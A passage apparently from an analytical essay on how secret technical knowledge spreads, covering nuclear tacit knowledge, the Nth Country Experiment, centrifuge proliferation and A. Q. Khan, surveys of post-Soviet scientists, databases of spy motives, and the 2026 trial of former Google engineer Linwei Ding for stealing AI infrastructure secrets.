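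Adding France to the comparison does not help much. Its returning scientists knew about reactors and plutonium chemistry but had not worked on the bomb itself. France did not test a bomb until 1960, but its government did not commit to one until the 1950s, so the late test is weak evidence of how much that gap in knowledge mattered.

Dennis writes that Britain and the Soviet Union both had trouble copying the American device. The Soviet Union had the plans but still had to create a whole nuclear industry, and its engineers had to reinvent processes that the Americans had already developed. The British had difficulty assembling the weapon in flight, which the Americans had done in wartime. They feared that the bomb might arm itself, and ended up with a slightly different implosion design. Dennis concludes that tacit knowledge "didn't so much move as it was invented anew".

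This description is convincing, but it does not show how much of the time went into recovering lost skills. Reactors and chemical plants take years to build even when the builders know how. The British change of design may also have come more from caution about safety than from missing know-how.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designed American nuclear weapons, began an experiment to learn how far a new nuclear state could get with published information alone. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* quotes project documents, according to which the aim was to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and analysts in Washington had begun to worry about which "Nth country" might be next. Most details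 of the experiment come from two heavily censored reports published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that campaigns for the release of government records.

Livermore began the experiment with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson from Berkeley and David Pipkorn from the University of Illinois. Robert Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. The managers had expected the work to take a year, but it took about three, with the physicists working part-time for a total of about three person-years.

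The participants could read only unclassified material and had to avoid any contact with secret work. They still needed security clearances, because American law made any weapon design they produced secret as soon as they wrote it down. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, since a facial expression might have revealed that they had guessed right. They could ask for unclassified technical help and use the laboratory's computers.

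Dobson and Pipkorn had to choose one fissile material, because the imaginary country could not afford two. They chose plutonium and implosion, although they recognised that they could have finished a gun-type uranium bomb much sooner. They thought implosion had more potential for later development, and they found it more interesting. Two Livermore critics, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, said this was a logical choice for a scientist, but that a real government might care more about quick results.

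The team had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later. In April 1967 it put the bomb through a "hypothetical test". Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing officials, including staff from the CIA and Los Alamos, before anyone told them whether the design would have worked. James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer, finally said that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion. The bomb was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck, and a machine shop could have made it from the drawings. Nobody built it, and Livermore counted the experiment as a success because its own experts believed the design would work.

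The experiment also left out plutonium production, the most expensive part of a real program. An appendix to the report estimated that producing 50 kilograms of plutonium would require a 200-megawatt reactor, 100 tons of uranium and plants to process both metals. These facilities would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would employ several hundred people. The participants also assumed that their country would have explosives factories, workshops for the components and a bunker for experiments, and did not have to get any of these working themselves.

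Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done the same. Livermore hired selectively, and he placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. The three may also have learned things they were not supposed to know. They kept a record of possible security leaks they noticed at the laboratory and in published work, but the government has censored it, so outsiders cannot judge how much the leaks helped.

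Despite these gaps, the result puts a rough limit on how much time a stolen basic design could save by the mid-1960s. Theft could save a state with equally good physicists about three years of work by a very small team, and a larger team could probably do the same work faster. The limit does not apply to the 1940s. Dobson and his colleagues noted that, unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they had known from the start that a bomb was possible. They could also read two decades of literature on shock waves, explosives and reactors.

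### Livermore's own failed tests

Livermore's early history seems to suggest the opposite. The government founded it in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, and its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge at Los Alamos. Dennis recounts that their first two tests still fizzled. One explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device.

Dennis attributes the Livermore designers' failure to a lack of tacit knowledge, since they had never built a bomb. But he also reports that they wanted to make weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos and used novel materials and techniques. So they were not copying the working bombs that the documents described. Their failure shows that documents do not supply the judgement needed to design something different. It is weaker evidence that competent people with full documentation would fail to make a copy.

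This difference largely reconciles the two episodes. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment stayed close to a type of bomb that they knew had worked in 1945, and they did not need to make it small or efficient. They also never had to test it. A country in their position would have had nobody like Frank to tell it that the design was sound. The participants were confident that their bomb did not need testing, but the Livermore designers had presumably expected their devices to work too.

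### The argument from tacit knowledge

In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi used the history of weapons design to argue that nuclear weapons could in some sense be "uninvented". They argued that, contrary to what people usually think, the knowledge needed to build a bomb can't all be written down. It could therefore be lost even if the documents survived, and a state that stole them might still not have what it needed.

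Their next premise is that making a bomb also takes tacit knowledge. In a summary of their paper for The Independent, they point to how badly the physicists underestimated the task. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering the physicists had not foreseen.

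Later weapons work also supports this premise. American designers rely on computer simulations, and Dennis, drawing partly on MacKenzie and Spinardi, reports that between 10 and 30 percent of American nuclear tests served to check these programs rather than a particular weapon. Designers were often pleased if a result came within 25 percent of the prediction. Someone has to judge when a simulation is good enough, and at the height of the Cold War only about 50 people in the United States had the judgement to do so.

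MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that people acquire such skills by working alongside those who have them, or by painful trial and error, so a state that obtains only documents must repeat part of the invention. They find this pattern in the histories of several national programs. If they are right, weapons should spread more slowly than the documents do. And if every state stopped designing and testing weapons, the skills would disappear as the designers retired, and a later generation would have to rediscover them.

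The Nth Country Experiment is an obvious objection to the second premise. The evidence about simulations and the 50 designers concerns advanced warheads, in which small changes can ruin the result. Designing a crude bomb with generous margins takes much less judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi could fairly reply that the three physicists produced only a drawing, and that the experiment didn't test the skills of machinists and explosives workers. Frank had some sympathy with their position. In the briefings he said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer knowledge and understanding.

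The conclusion that weapons could be uninvented also seems too strong. The first Soviet, British, French and Chinese tests all worked, so missing skills did not prevent careful newcomers from succeeding within several years. A newcomer also knows that a bomb is possible and can hire people with the necessary skills in metallurgy, electronics and explosives from ordinary industry. As industry improves, less is left to reinvent. The claim that missing skills cause delay is still plausible. Dennis similarly calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, and expects it to cause more early failures and higher costs.

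According to press reports that Dennis cites with some caution, China gave Pakistan a bomb design in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. Dennis thinks this help hardly sped up Pakistan's own bomb, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one. If the reports are correct, the case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument better than the Livermore tests do, since the Pakistanis were apparently trying to copy a design that worked. But Dennis does not say how long they would have taken without China's help.

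### Centrifuges in twenty countries

The centrifuge made it much easier to produce fissile material, which the Nth Country Experiment had assumed was available. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined how twenty countries had developed centrifuges. He concludes that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s machine without foreign help or materials that export controls could deny them. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes a passage in which Kemp compares a centrifuge plant with the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, which covered 44 acres and employed 12,000 people at its peak. With centrifuges, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year in a space the size of a school cafeteria. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

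Most of the countries built enrichment facilities without outside help, although published counts differ slightly. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, puts the number at thirteen of the twenty states and reports that several others could have done so. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". These may be different categories, since a small team could still have had some foreign help, but either count is about two thirds of the programs.

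Countries that worked without foreign help could still draw on earlier work. Jenkins notes that the information a state needs has long been public, and a large part of it goes back to Zippe, whose 1960 report from Virginia reached libraries and foreign laboratories. A briefing on Zippe's work for Hans Kronberger, who directed research at the British atomic energy authority, led Britain to take up the centrifuge again and eventually to join Urenco. A country could learn from the report without a foreign adviser or stolen information and still benefit from what Zippe had carried out of the Soviet Union. Kemp's results are therefore better evidence that states no longer need a carrier than that carriers never mattered.

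The teams were often small. Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, began working on Zippe's type of centrifuge in 1960. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the company's team never had more than 15 people. Within 15 months the team could make every component itself and run a cascade at 80 percent efficiency. Australia started with two engineers, and three to six researchers worked on its centrifuge for the first three years. A former member of Brazil's program put its early staff at 15 to 20, while José Goldemberg, a former science secretary, remembered about ten.

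These figures are for the number of people needed to develop a centrifuge, and a production plant needs more. Brazil's program eventually grew to between 100 and 150 people and had cost about $250 million by 2005. Union Carbide's team also had the support of American industry.

Kemp's explanation is that the technology has stood still while the rest of the world has caught up. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his team had studied 21 programs and talked to technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He found that technology had once been a real barrier, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Khan copied his blueprints during that period, so even if Kemp is right about today, a theft in 1974 or 1975 could have saved a poor country a good deal of time.

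It is hard to tell from these histories whether earlier experience with centrifuges speeds up a program. Some countries had worked on the older type that Jesse Beams developed in Virginia before they turned to the Soviet one. On average, this shortened development by only 0.3 months, with a margin of error of 11.8 months, so the benefit could be nothing or about a year. There are too few programs, and most lack reliable budget figures, so we cannot determine statistically how much a head start helps.

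### What American analysts expected

American officials had tried to estimate the value of foreign know-how long before Khan. In 1960 and again in 1964, Union Carbide forecast how long countries at different levels of industry and education would need to build a small, secret centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for nuclear weapons. The 1964 study also estimated how much faster these countries could build one if they knew about American developments.

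| Type of country | Examples in the 1964 study | 1960 forecast | 1964 forecast, without American know-how | 1964 forecast, with American know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Sweden, Japan, West Germany | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Brazil, India, Israel | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Little industry | Egypt, Peru, Pakistan | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Not possible alone | about 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

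These forecasts, which the National Security Archive summarises, are unusual because the analysts put a number on the value of know-how before there was a case to explain. They thought it would save three years for an industrial country and two years for an intermediate one. For a country with little industry, they thought outside help would determine whether it succeeded. Holloway's estimate for the Soviet Union is similar in size, but that may be a coincidence, because he was writing about a different technology and a much larger program.

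Pakistan's experience fits the forecast quite well. Even with foreign designs and much imported equipment, Pakistan took about ten years to enrich enough uranium for a weapon. But the analysts had in mind Pakistan as it was in 1964. If Kemp is right about how industry spread in the following decades, their claim that such a country could not succeed alone was already becoming outdated when Khan returned to Pakistan.

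The forecasts may also have been too cautious. Union Carbide's own team had mastered the machine in 15 months, yet the company lengthened its estimates between 1960 and 1964. Perhaps it had learned how hard it is to connect many centrifuges into a cascade. In 1960 it had noted that nobody was known to have run even two together. Algie Wells, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, thought in the same period that 20 to 30 countries had the skills to develop the technology.

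### Did Khan's designs speed Pakistan up?

The usual view is that Khan's designs were decisive. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation about illicit trade, argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and so concentrated on buying abroad. Khan's reliance on European suppliers supports this view. But a country that bought its parts abroad might still have been able to make simpler ones itself.

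Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the stolen plans slowed Pakistan down. Pakistani engineers had intended to build a simple centrifuge with a single short rotor. Khan's design was a longer type with bellows, which performed better but was much harder to make. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, according to the historian Mansoor Ahmed, and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or tolerances. Pakistan had to replan the whole enrichment project when it switched to Khan's machine.

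Montgomery supports this with a comparison from Kemp, who estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its eventual design. Countries that developed the simpler machine by themselves took an average of two years. By this comparison, Khan delayed Pakistan by about four years.

That number is hard to accept as it stands. Kemp compares Pakistan's work on a difficult machine with other countries' work on a simple one, and many of those countries had better industry. Pakistani engineers might have needed more than two years for the simple design too. The result also depends on which milestone one measures to, since Khan's laboratory first enriched uranium only about three years after the project began. A more powerful centrifuge may also have been worth waiting for, because a plant needs fewer of them. The fairest comparison would be with the date when Pakistan could have produced enough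 uranium for a bomb using the simpler machines, which nobody knows.

Some of the evidence about the abandoned design also comes from people with a stake in the question. Ahmed interviewed Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, the engineer who ran the centrifuge project before Khan took it over. Mahmood had as much reason to believe that his own plan would have worked as Khan had to claim that Pakistan needed him.

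Montgomery also repeats Kemp's finding that Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it. This does not fit easily with the reports that Pakistan's P-1 shared features with the Dutch 4-M, which was still under development when Khan was in the Netherlands. If Pakistan combined parts of several designs, both accounts could be partly true, but then it is misleading to speak of a single stolen design that was either good or bad.

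Khan probably saved Pakistan time, mainly through his contacts and his ability to get the right parts. The drawings may have helped less than most accounts suggest. The evidence is not good enough to estimate how many years he saved.

The argument that the designs were of limited use is stronger for Khan's later customers. Montgomery points out that Iran recognised the weakness of its first centrifuge but could not test one based on a new design until 2009. Libya never produced enriched uranium for a weapon. North Korea did better because it chose the superior P-2 centrifuge and probably made the parts itself by 2009. But it used plutonium for its first nuclear test in 2006, so Khan's technology did not make that test happen sooner.

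Buying the same centrifuges also made these countries easier to catch. Once Western intelligence services knew which parts Khan's centrifuges needed, they could look for the same orders elsewhere. By 2000 American and British agencies knew that he was shipping equipment to Libya, and they followed the centrifuge parts from the factory to the ship that the authorities stopped in 2003. Montgomery adds that knowledge of the design helped later efforts to sabotage Iran's centrifuges, including the Stuxnet computer virus. A program that developed its own machine would have revealed less, so a full estimate of the time saved has to subtract the delays that followed discovery.

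### Management as the bottleneck

Several of these cases suggest that the ability to run a large technical project matters more than access to secrets. Jacques Hymans argued this in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). In his view, nuclear programs depend on scientists and engineers who can work to professional standards, admit mistakes and correct them. Leaders who treat the state as their personal property tend to interfere, demand quick results and reward loyalty. This wastes years, even when a program has plenty of money and foreign technology.

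This theory helps explain why so few of the many countries that could build nuclear weapons have them. According to Montgomery, who draws on Hymans and others, personal dictatorships seem to try for the bomb more often than other governments but succeed less often, with military regimes as an exception. Kemp, quoted in MIT News, thinks that running a research program is the part that is still hard, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their own political and bureaucratic institutions. He also believes that export controls can make such weaknesses worse, which is one reason he wants to keep them.

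Libya shows the problem most clearly. Khan's network offered it nearly everything, but Khan said that Libya and Iran lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how to use what he sold. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have operated a complete weapons plant if one had arrived. But bad management may not have been the cause. Libya may have wanted the program partly as a bargaining chip, which would have given its leaders less reason to make it work.

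Pakistan doesn't fit Hymans's argument well. Its uranium and plutonium programs competed harmfully with each other, and the government exercised little control over Khan, but Pakistan still got the bomb. Bad management may have delayed the effort without stopping it. A determined government with enough capable engineers can apparently succeed despite a good deal of waste.

The importance of management also makes it harder to measure the value of leaks by comparing countries. Montgomery notes that the states that seek foreign help are often those least able to use it. If so, programs with help will look slow even when the help was useful, because stronger countries did not need to ask. The same problem affects Kemp's comparison of Pakistan with countries that worked alone. Separating the effect of help from that of management would require states that differed only in whether they had help,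 and there are too few nuclear programs to provide them.

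## What surveys and espionage databases say about motive

There have been too few nuclear programs for reliable statistics, but enough weapons scientists and spies to count. The famous cases are a biased sample. Historians know about Fuchs and Khan because someone exposed them and their leaks had large effects, while few biographies cover scientists who knew as much and passed nothing on.

### Surveys of Russian scientists

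After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of the 30,000 to 75,000 senior specialists who had worked in its weapons institutes lost much of their pay or their government-supported work. Western governments feared that these specialists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

The Russian sociologist Valentin Tikhonov surveyed staff in five nuclear cities and at three missile enterprises. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001), more than 62 percent of employees in the nuclear cities earned less than $50 a month, and 58 percent of the experts had taken second jobs. But only 14 percent wanted to work outside Russia. At the missile enterprises, only 28 percent had second jobs, but 25 percent wanted to emigrate and 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex. Hardship was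 evidently not the only reason people wanted to leave. The 21 percent figure is hard to interpret, because "another country" could mean the United States as easily as North Korea.

Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Livermore laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber asked Russian scientists about particular countries. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) reports that a fifth of those surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, the survey covered more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty institutes, and 21 percent were likely to consider moving to states such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their fields. Women, older scientists and people in or near Moscow were less willing, while experience of weapons research made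 no difference.

The last finding shows that the sample included people who had never worked on weapons. The atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey left out the people who worked there, including those in the nuclear weapons laboratories.

The survey is also better evidence of how many scientists would have listened to an offer than of how many would have accepted one. Scientists could easily say they would consider a job in Syria, but taking one meant finding an employer, uprooting a family and perhaps getting past the security services. If 21 percent of all senior Soviet specialists had been ready to go, there would have been between 6,000 and 16,000 potential emigrants, far more than anyone has identified. The work might also have been civilian. On the other hand, some scientists may have hidden their willingness from the interviewers.

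### Paying scientists to stay

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar center in Kyiv followed. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's auditors, scientists proposed projects through their institutes, on subjects such as cancer drugs or reactor safety. Their own government had to approve each proposal and certify their weapons experience. American officials then checked whether the project had scientific merit and whether it could help a weapons program. They rejected a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads.

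The centers paid participants through their personal bank accounts. Senior weapons scientists received $20 to $22 a day, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. By the end of 2000 the United States had funded 590 projects employing about 9,700 senior scientists. In 2000 three quarters of these scientists spent four and a half months or less on the projects, and under the agreements, auditors could not track what they did for the rest of the year. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal.

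The US Department of Energy started a separate program in 1994 that brought in American companies to create lasting private jobs. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that the department had overstated the results. Of the roughly 6,450 scientists paid through 97 projects, more than half had never claimed any weapons experience, and 972 were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The department credited one Russian institute with 350 new jobs, but officials there counted only 160, most of them part-time. Although the program was not meant to help former weapons institutes renew their staff, officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, some of whom might otherwise have gone to the West.

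These audits measured activity, which is much easier to check than a change in intentions. In GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* testimony to the Senate in late 2001, officials said they might never know whether the aid had reduced any one scientist's desire to sell his or her skills. A White House review, *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*, rated the State Department's work "moderately effective" in 2004, with scores of 100 percent for purpose and design and 60 percent for results.

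In the PONARS Eurasia policy memo *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball and Gerber wrote that they had seen no evidence that the programs were effective. They tried to provide some with their survey. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied. Twelve percent of the recipients were willing to move to one of the four named states, compared with 25 percent of the other respondents. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

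With about 300 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. But the grants were not assigned at random. Scientists who sought and won Western money may already have had more contacts in the West, better prospects at home or less sympathy for the governments in question. Recipients of Western grants were also less willing to go than scientists with only Russian grants, so general ability to win funding is probably not the whole explanation, though an existing preference for the West could be.

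The most useful comparison would be between successful and unsuccessful applicants, since both groups wanted Western grants, but Ball's figures combine the unsuccessful applicants with people who never applied. There were only about 75 unsuccessful applicants, so a figure for them alone would have had a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

The State Department program under evaluation paid for the survey, and recipients had an obvious reason to give answers that would please their sponsors. The published figures also seem slightly inconsistent. If half the sample was at 12 percent and half at 25, the average should be 18.5 percent, not 21. Perhaps Ball adjusted the group figures for age and other differences, but the lecture summary includes no explanation.

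### The exodus that did not happen

Hardly any Soviet weapons scientists are known to have moved to the states that Western governments worried about. In the introduction to Tikhonov's *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (2001), Alexander Pikayev and Jon Wolfsthal describe only one known attempt by a large group. In 1992, missile experts from the city of Miass boarded a plane for North Korea at a Moscow airport, but the authorities took them off at the last minute. There were also unconfirmed reports in 2000 that three experts from a former Soviet country had joined the Taliban.

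The record is less complete for biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* cites a Pentagon adviser's estimate that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated. Some went to the United States and Europe, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. Igor Domaradskij, a former institute director, wrote in his memoirs that he was desperate for work in 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy.

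Western grants can explain only part of this restraint. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, but the Moscow center did not start funding projects until 1994. Scientists had therefore stayed through some of the worst years before the money arrived, although the promise of it may have encouraged some to wait. Even in 2000, only about 6,500 senior scientists worked on American-funded projects at the two centers, or between 9 and 22 percent of the estimated total.

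Many scientists who left had better places to go. Pikayev said in Dawn's *Leftover nuclear nightmares* (2001) that many had left the closed cities for the West. Others moved into private business in Russia. The Miass case shows that the security services could stop people from leaving. Most scientists in Ball's survey favoured controls on weapons researchers working abroad. They also expressed a strong sense of national duty and of responsibility for how others used their research.

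Foreign demand for Russian scientists may also have been low. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states relied mostly on their own nationals, which would help explain why few recruited Russians. But some foreign governments were interested. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, recounts a report by two American journalists that Iranian officials had widely tried to recruit Russian biological weapons scientists. The heads of their institutes acknowledged the Iranian visits but said they had no interest in helping to develop weapons.

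Scientists could also pass on knowledge without emigrating. Pikayev and Wolfsthal warned that they could do it by telephone, fax or computer. Parrish and Robinson (2000) thought the danger increasingly lay in foreigners coming to learn. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. The absence of an exodus is therefore good evidence that few scientists moved, but it is not good evidence that little knowledge spread.

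### Counting American spies

Unlike surveys, which ask people what they might do, espionage databases record what people did. The most detailed public count comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a Pentagon research group founded after a navy spy ring was discovered in 1985. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans, most of whom were convicted of spying or related crimes. It also includes people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial, if there was clear evidence against them.

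Coders read news reports, biographies and other published accounts, then assigned each person a main motive, with secondary ones where the evidence suggested them. They preferred evidence from the time of the crime because spies tend to describe their intentions more favorably after arrest. For some people, they had only these later statements. Herbig calls the ranking of motives "necessarily a subjective judgment".

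| Main motive | Began spying 1947–1979 | Began spying 1980–1989 | Began spying 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties, including ideology | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total people | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Money was the main motive for 44 percent of the first group, 63 percent of the second and 37 percent of the third. The share was highest in the 1980s partly because many young servicemen tried to sell secrets, often without success. Divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause before the United States, rose to 35 percent after 1990, making them almost as common as money. This category includes both communism and attachment to another country, so the figures cannot show whether ideology and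 national loyalty changed in different ways. Resentment became less common as a main motive in the 1980s and then became more common again.

Most of the 67 spies who began after 1990 had more than one motive. Money was a main or secondary motive for 37 of them, or 55 percent. Herbig's executive summary gives 28 percent, but that is money's share of all the motives recorded, not of people. This way of counting also obscures how common the wish for recognition had become. It influenced 18 of the 67, but was the main motive for only one.

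The recent trend depends on which cases are counted and how espionage is defined. The Washington Times (2008) reported that in an earlier edition of the study, 17 of 37 spies since 1990 had acted mainly out of ideology or allegiance and only 10 for money. By 2017, with 30 more people in the group, money was slightly ahead. Herbig had warned in 2008 that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to show a trend. She thinks divided loyalties increased partly because people had closer ties abroad, but also because the study now covered leaks, export violations and other crimes as well as traditional spying.

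A database also cannot include undiscovered spies. Someone who offers documents for sale to strangers, or suddenly has unexplained cash, is probably easier to catch than someone who quietly helps a cause, which would inflate the share of cases attributed to money. Payment is also a poor guide to motive. Of the 94 people known to have received nothing, about half were caught before they could hand anything over, and only a quarter acted out of ideology or divided loyalties.

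### Money, ideology, coercion and ego

A simpler scheme sorts spies' motives under the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney 2014) traces its first appearance in print to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States. MICE makes sense as a list for recruiters, who can pay people, appeal to their beliefs, blackmail them or flatter them. But Fuchs, Hall and Khan all volunteered, as did 60 percent of the spies in Herbig's data since 1990.

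Fuchs, a convinced communist when he started spying, best fits the ideological category, though a coder who saw only his token £100 payment might have recorded his motive as money. Hall also sympathized with the Soviet Union, but his worry about an American nuclear monopoly was a prediction about what would keep the peace, and someone could have shared it without being a communist.

Khan is the hardest to classify. The patriotism behind his offer to Bhutto counts as ideology only if ideology includes love of one's country, and his ambition was not quite the same as ego. His later sales to Libya probably belong under money, so his classification depends on the period. Herbig's category of divided loyalties does not fit him much better, because he was loyal to his own state.

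MICE also has no obvious place for family. Greenglass's relatives drew him into spying, which is closer to Herbig's "ingratiation". And because MICE was designed to explain betrayal, it is little help in identifying carriers who broke no law, such as Kowarski and Goldschmidt, who both took valuable knowledge with them.

### Predicting what one person will do

The American database describes spies but does not compare them with colleagues who had the same access and did not spy. Debts, foreign relatives and resentment of an employer are common among people who never betray anything. Ball and Gerber's survey covers both willing and unwilling scientists, but the differences between them were too small to identify which individuals were willing to go. Even among those without a Western grant, three quarters were unwilling.

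Prediction is even harder because spying is rare. Suppose 10 people in a workforce of 100,000 will become spies, and a screening test identifies 9 of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of everyone else. No motive study comes close to this accuracy, but the test would still flag about 5,000 innocent people along with the 9 spies. An employer that acted on the results would put thousands of loyal staff under the kind of suspicion Peierls faced after Fuchs's arrest.

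## Court cases and job moves in AI

Companies own most of the valuable secrets in AI, so the most detailed records of people taking them come from criminal courts. In a trial, two sides contest the evidence, and a judge may explain where it falls short. The best-documented defendant, Linwei Ding, worked for Google rather than a shared program, so he is not a carrier in the strict sense. Far more know-how has moved through ordinary job changes, which leave little record of what people took with them.

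### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding, a Chinese national, moved to California at 23 and worked for two chip companies before Google hired him in 2019. The Wire China, a magazine that followed the trial closely, describes him as a mid-level engineer who worked on clustering. Clustering means connecting thousands of chips and dividing the work among them, because large AI models do not fit on one chip.

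From 2020 Ding was in touch with a recruiter in China, who introduced him to six companies there, with little success. Meituan, an internet company, thought he had too little experience of developing GPUs, the type of chip most AI developers use. Another company's technical staff noted that Google builds most of its infrastructure itself, so its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. The recruiter may have softened these replies, but they suggest that employers with money at stake doubted how well skills learned on Google's machines would transfer.

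In spring 2022 the recruiter found an employer who was more interested, Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. Yuan spoke to Ding in May and the next month offered him the job of chief technology officer, at about $14,000 a month. Ding began copying files in May as well. He pasted text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He uploaded more than 14,000 pages in all, of which prosecutors said 2,425 contained trade secrets.

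The files described the computing systems Google uses to train and run large models. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department's description does not include model weights or training methods. Ding had taken explicit knowledge of how to build and run a computing centre, which is of limited use without the chips to put in it.

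Ding had already uploaded nearly 600 documents when Yuan asked him in August 2022 whether Google's internal library was confidential. He answered that its documents were, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job".

After ChatGPT appeared that November, the two men planned to buy Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. They tried to raise $5 million to $8 million, but three prominent investment firms turned them down. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, wanted more detail on the implementation before it could judge whether the plan was feasible. Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator. Prosecutors said his product demonstration was a video of himself explaining Google's technology, and that he set up an email account in a Google vice-president's name to supply a reference.

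In October 2023 Ding founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, with two full-time employees and one part-time. MiraclePlus took a 7 percent stake. At MiraclePlus's demonstration day in Beijing, Ding said in one of his slides that his team had developed Google's platform and would "replicate and upgrade it" for China.

There is no sign that Zhisuan built this platform. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury he had never used the files or tried to sell them. But he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, when Zhisuan was about three months old. The lack of a product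 is therefore weak evidence of what the files might have been worth to a better-funded team with more time.

Google nearly missed the copying. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator questioned him by video. Ding, who was in China at the time, said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, so the investigator closed the case. Google looked again on 29 December only because someone tipped it off about his activities in Beijing. Ding was exposed because he had to advertise himself to attract investors. An engineer recruited by a government for a clandestine project would not need to speak at a public event.

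### The verdict, the acquittal and the sanctions

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria had let those counts go to trial because, as Courthouse News reported, the law does not require a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft.

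After the trial, Judge Chhabria focused on when Ding had formed his intentions. The copying ran until about April 2023, but Ding's dealings with possible state-linked customers came that autumn. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*, the judge said it was "very hard for me to conclude that he had that intent in April" from what Ding did months later.

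On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

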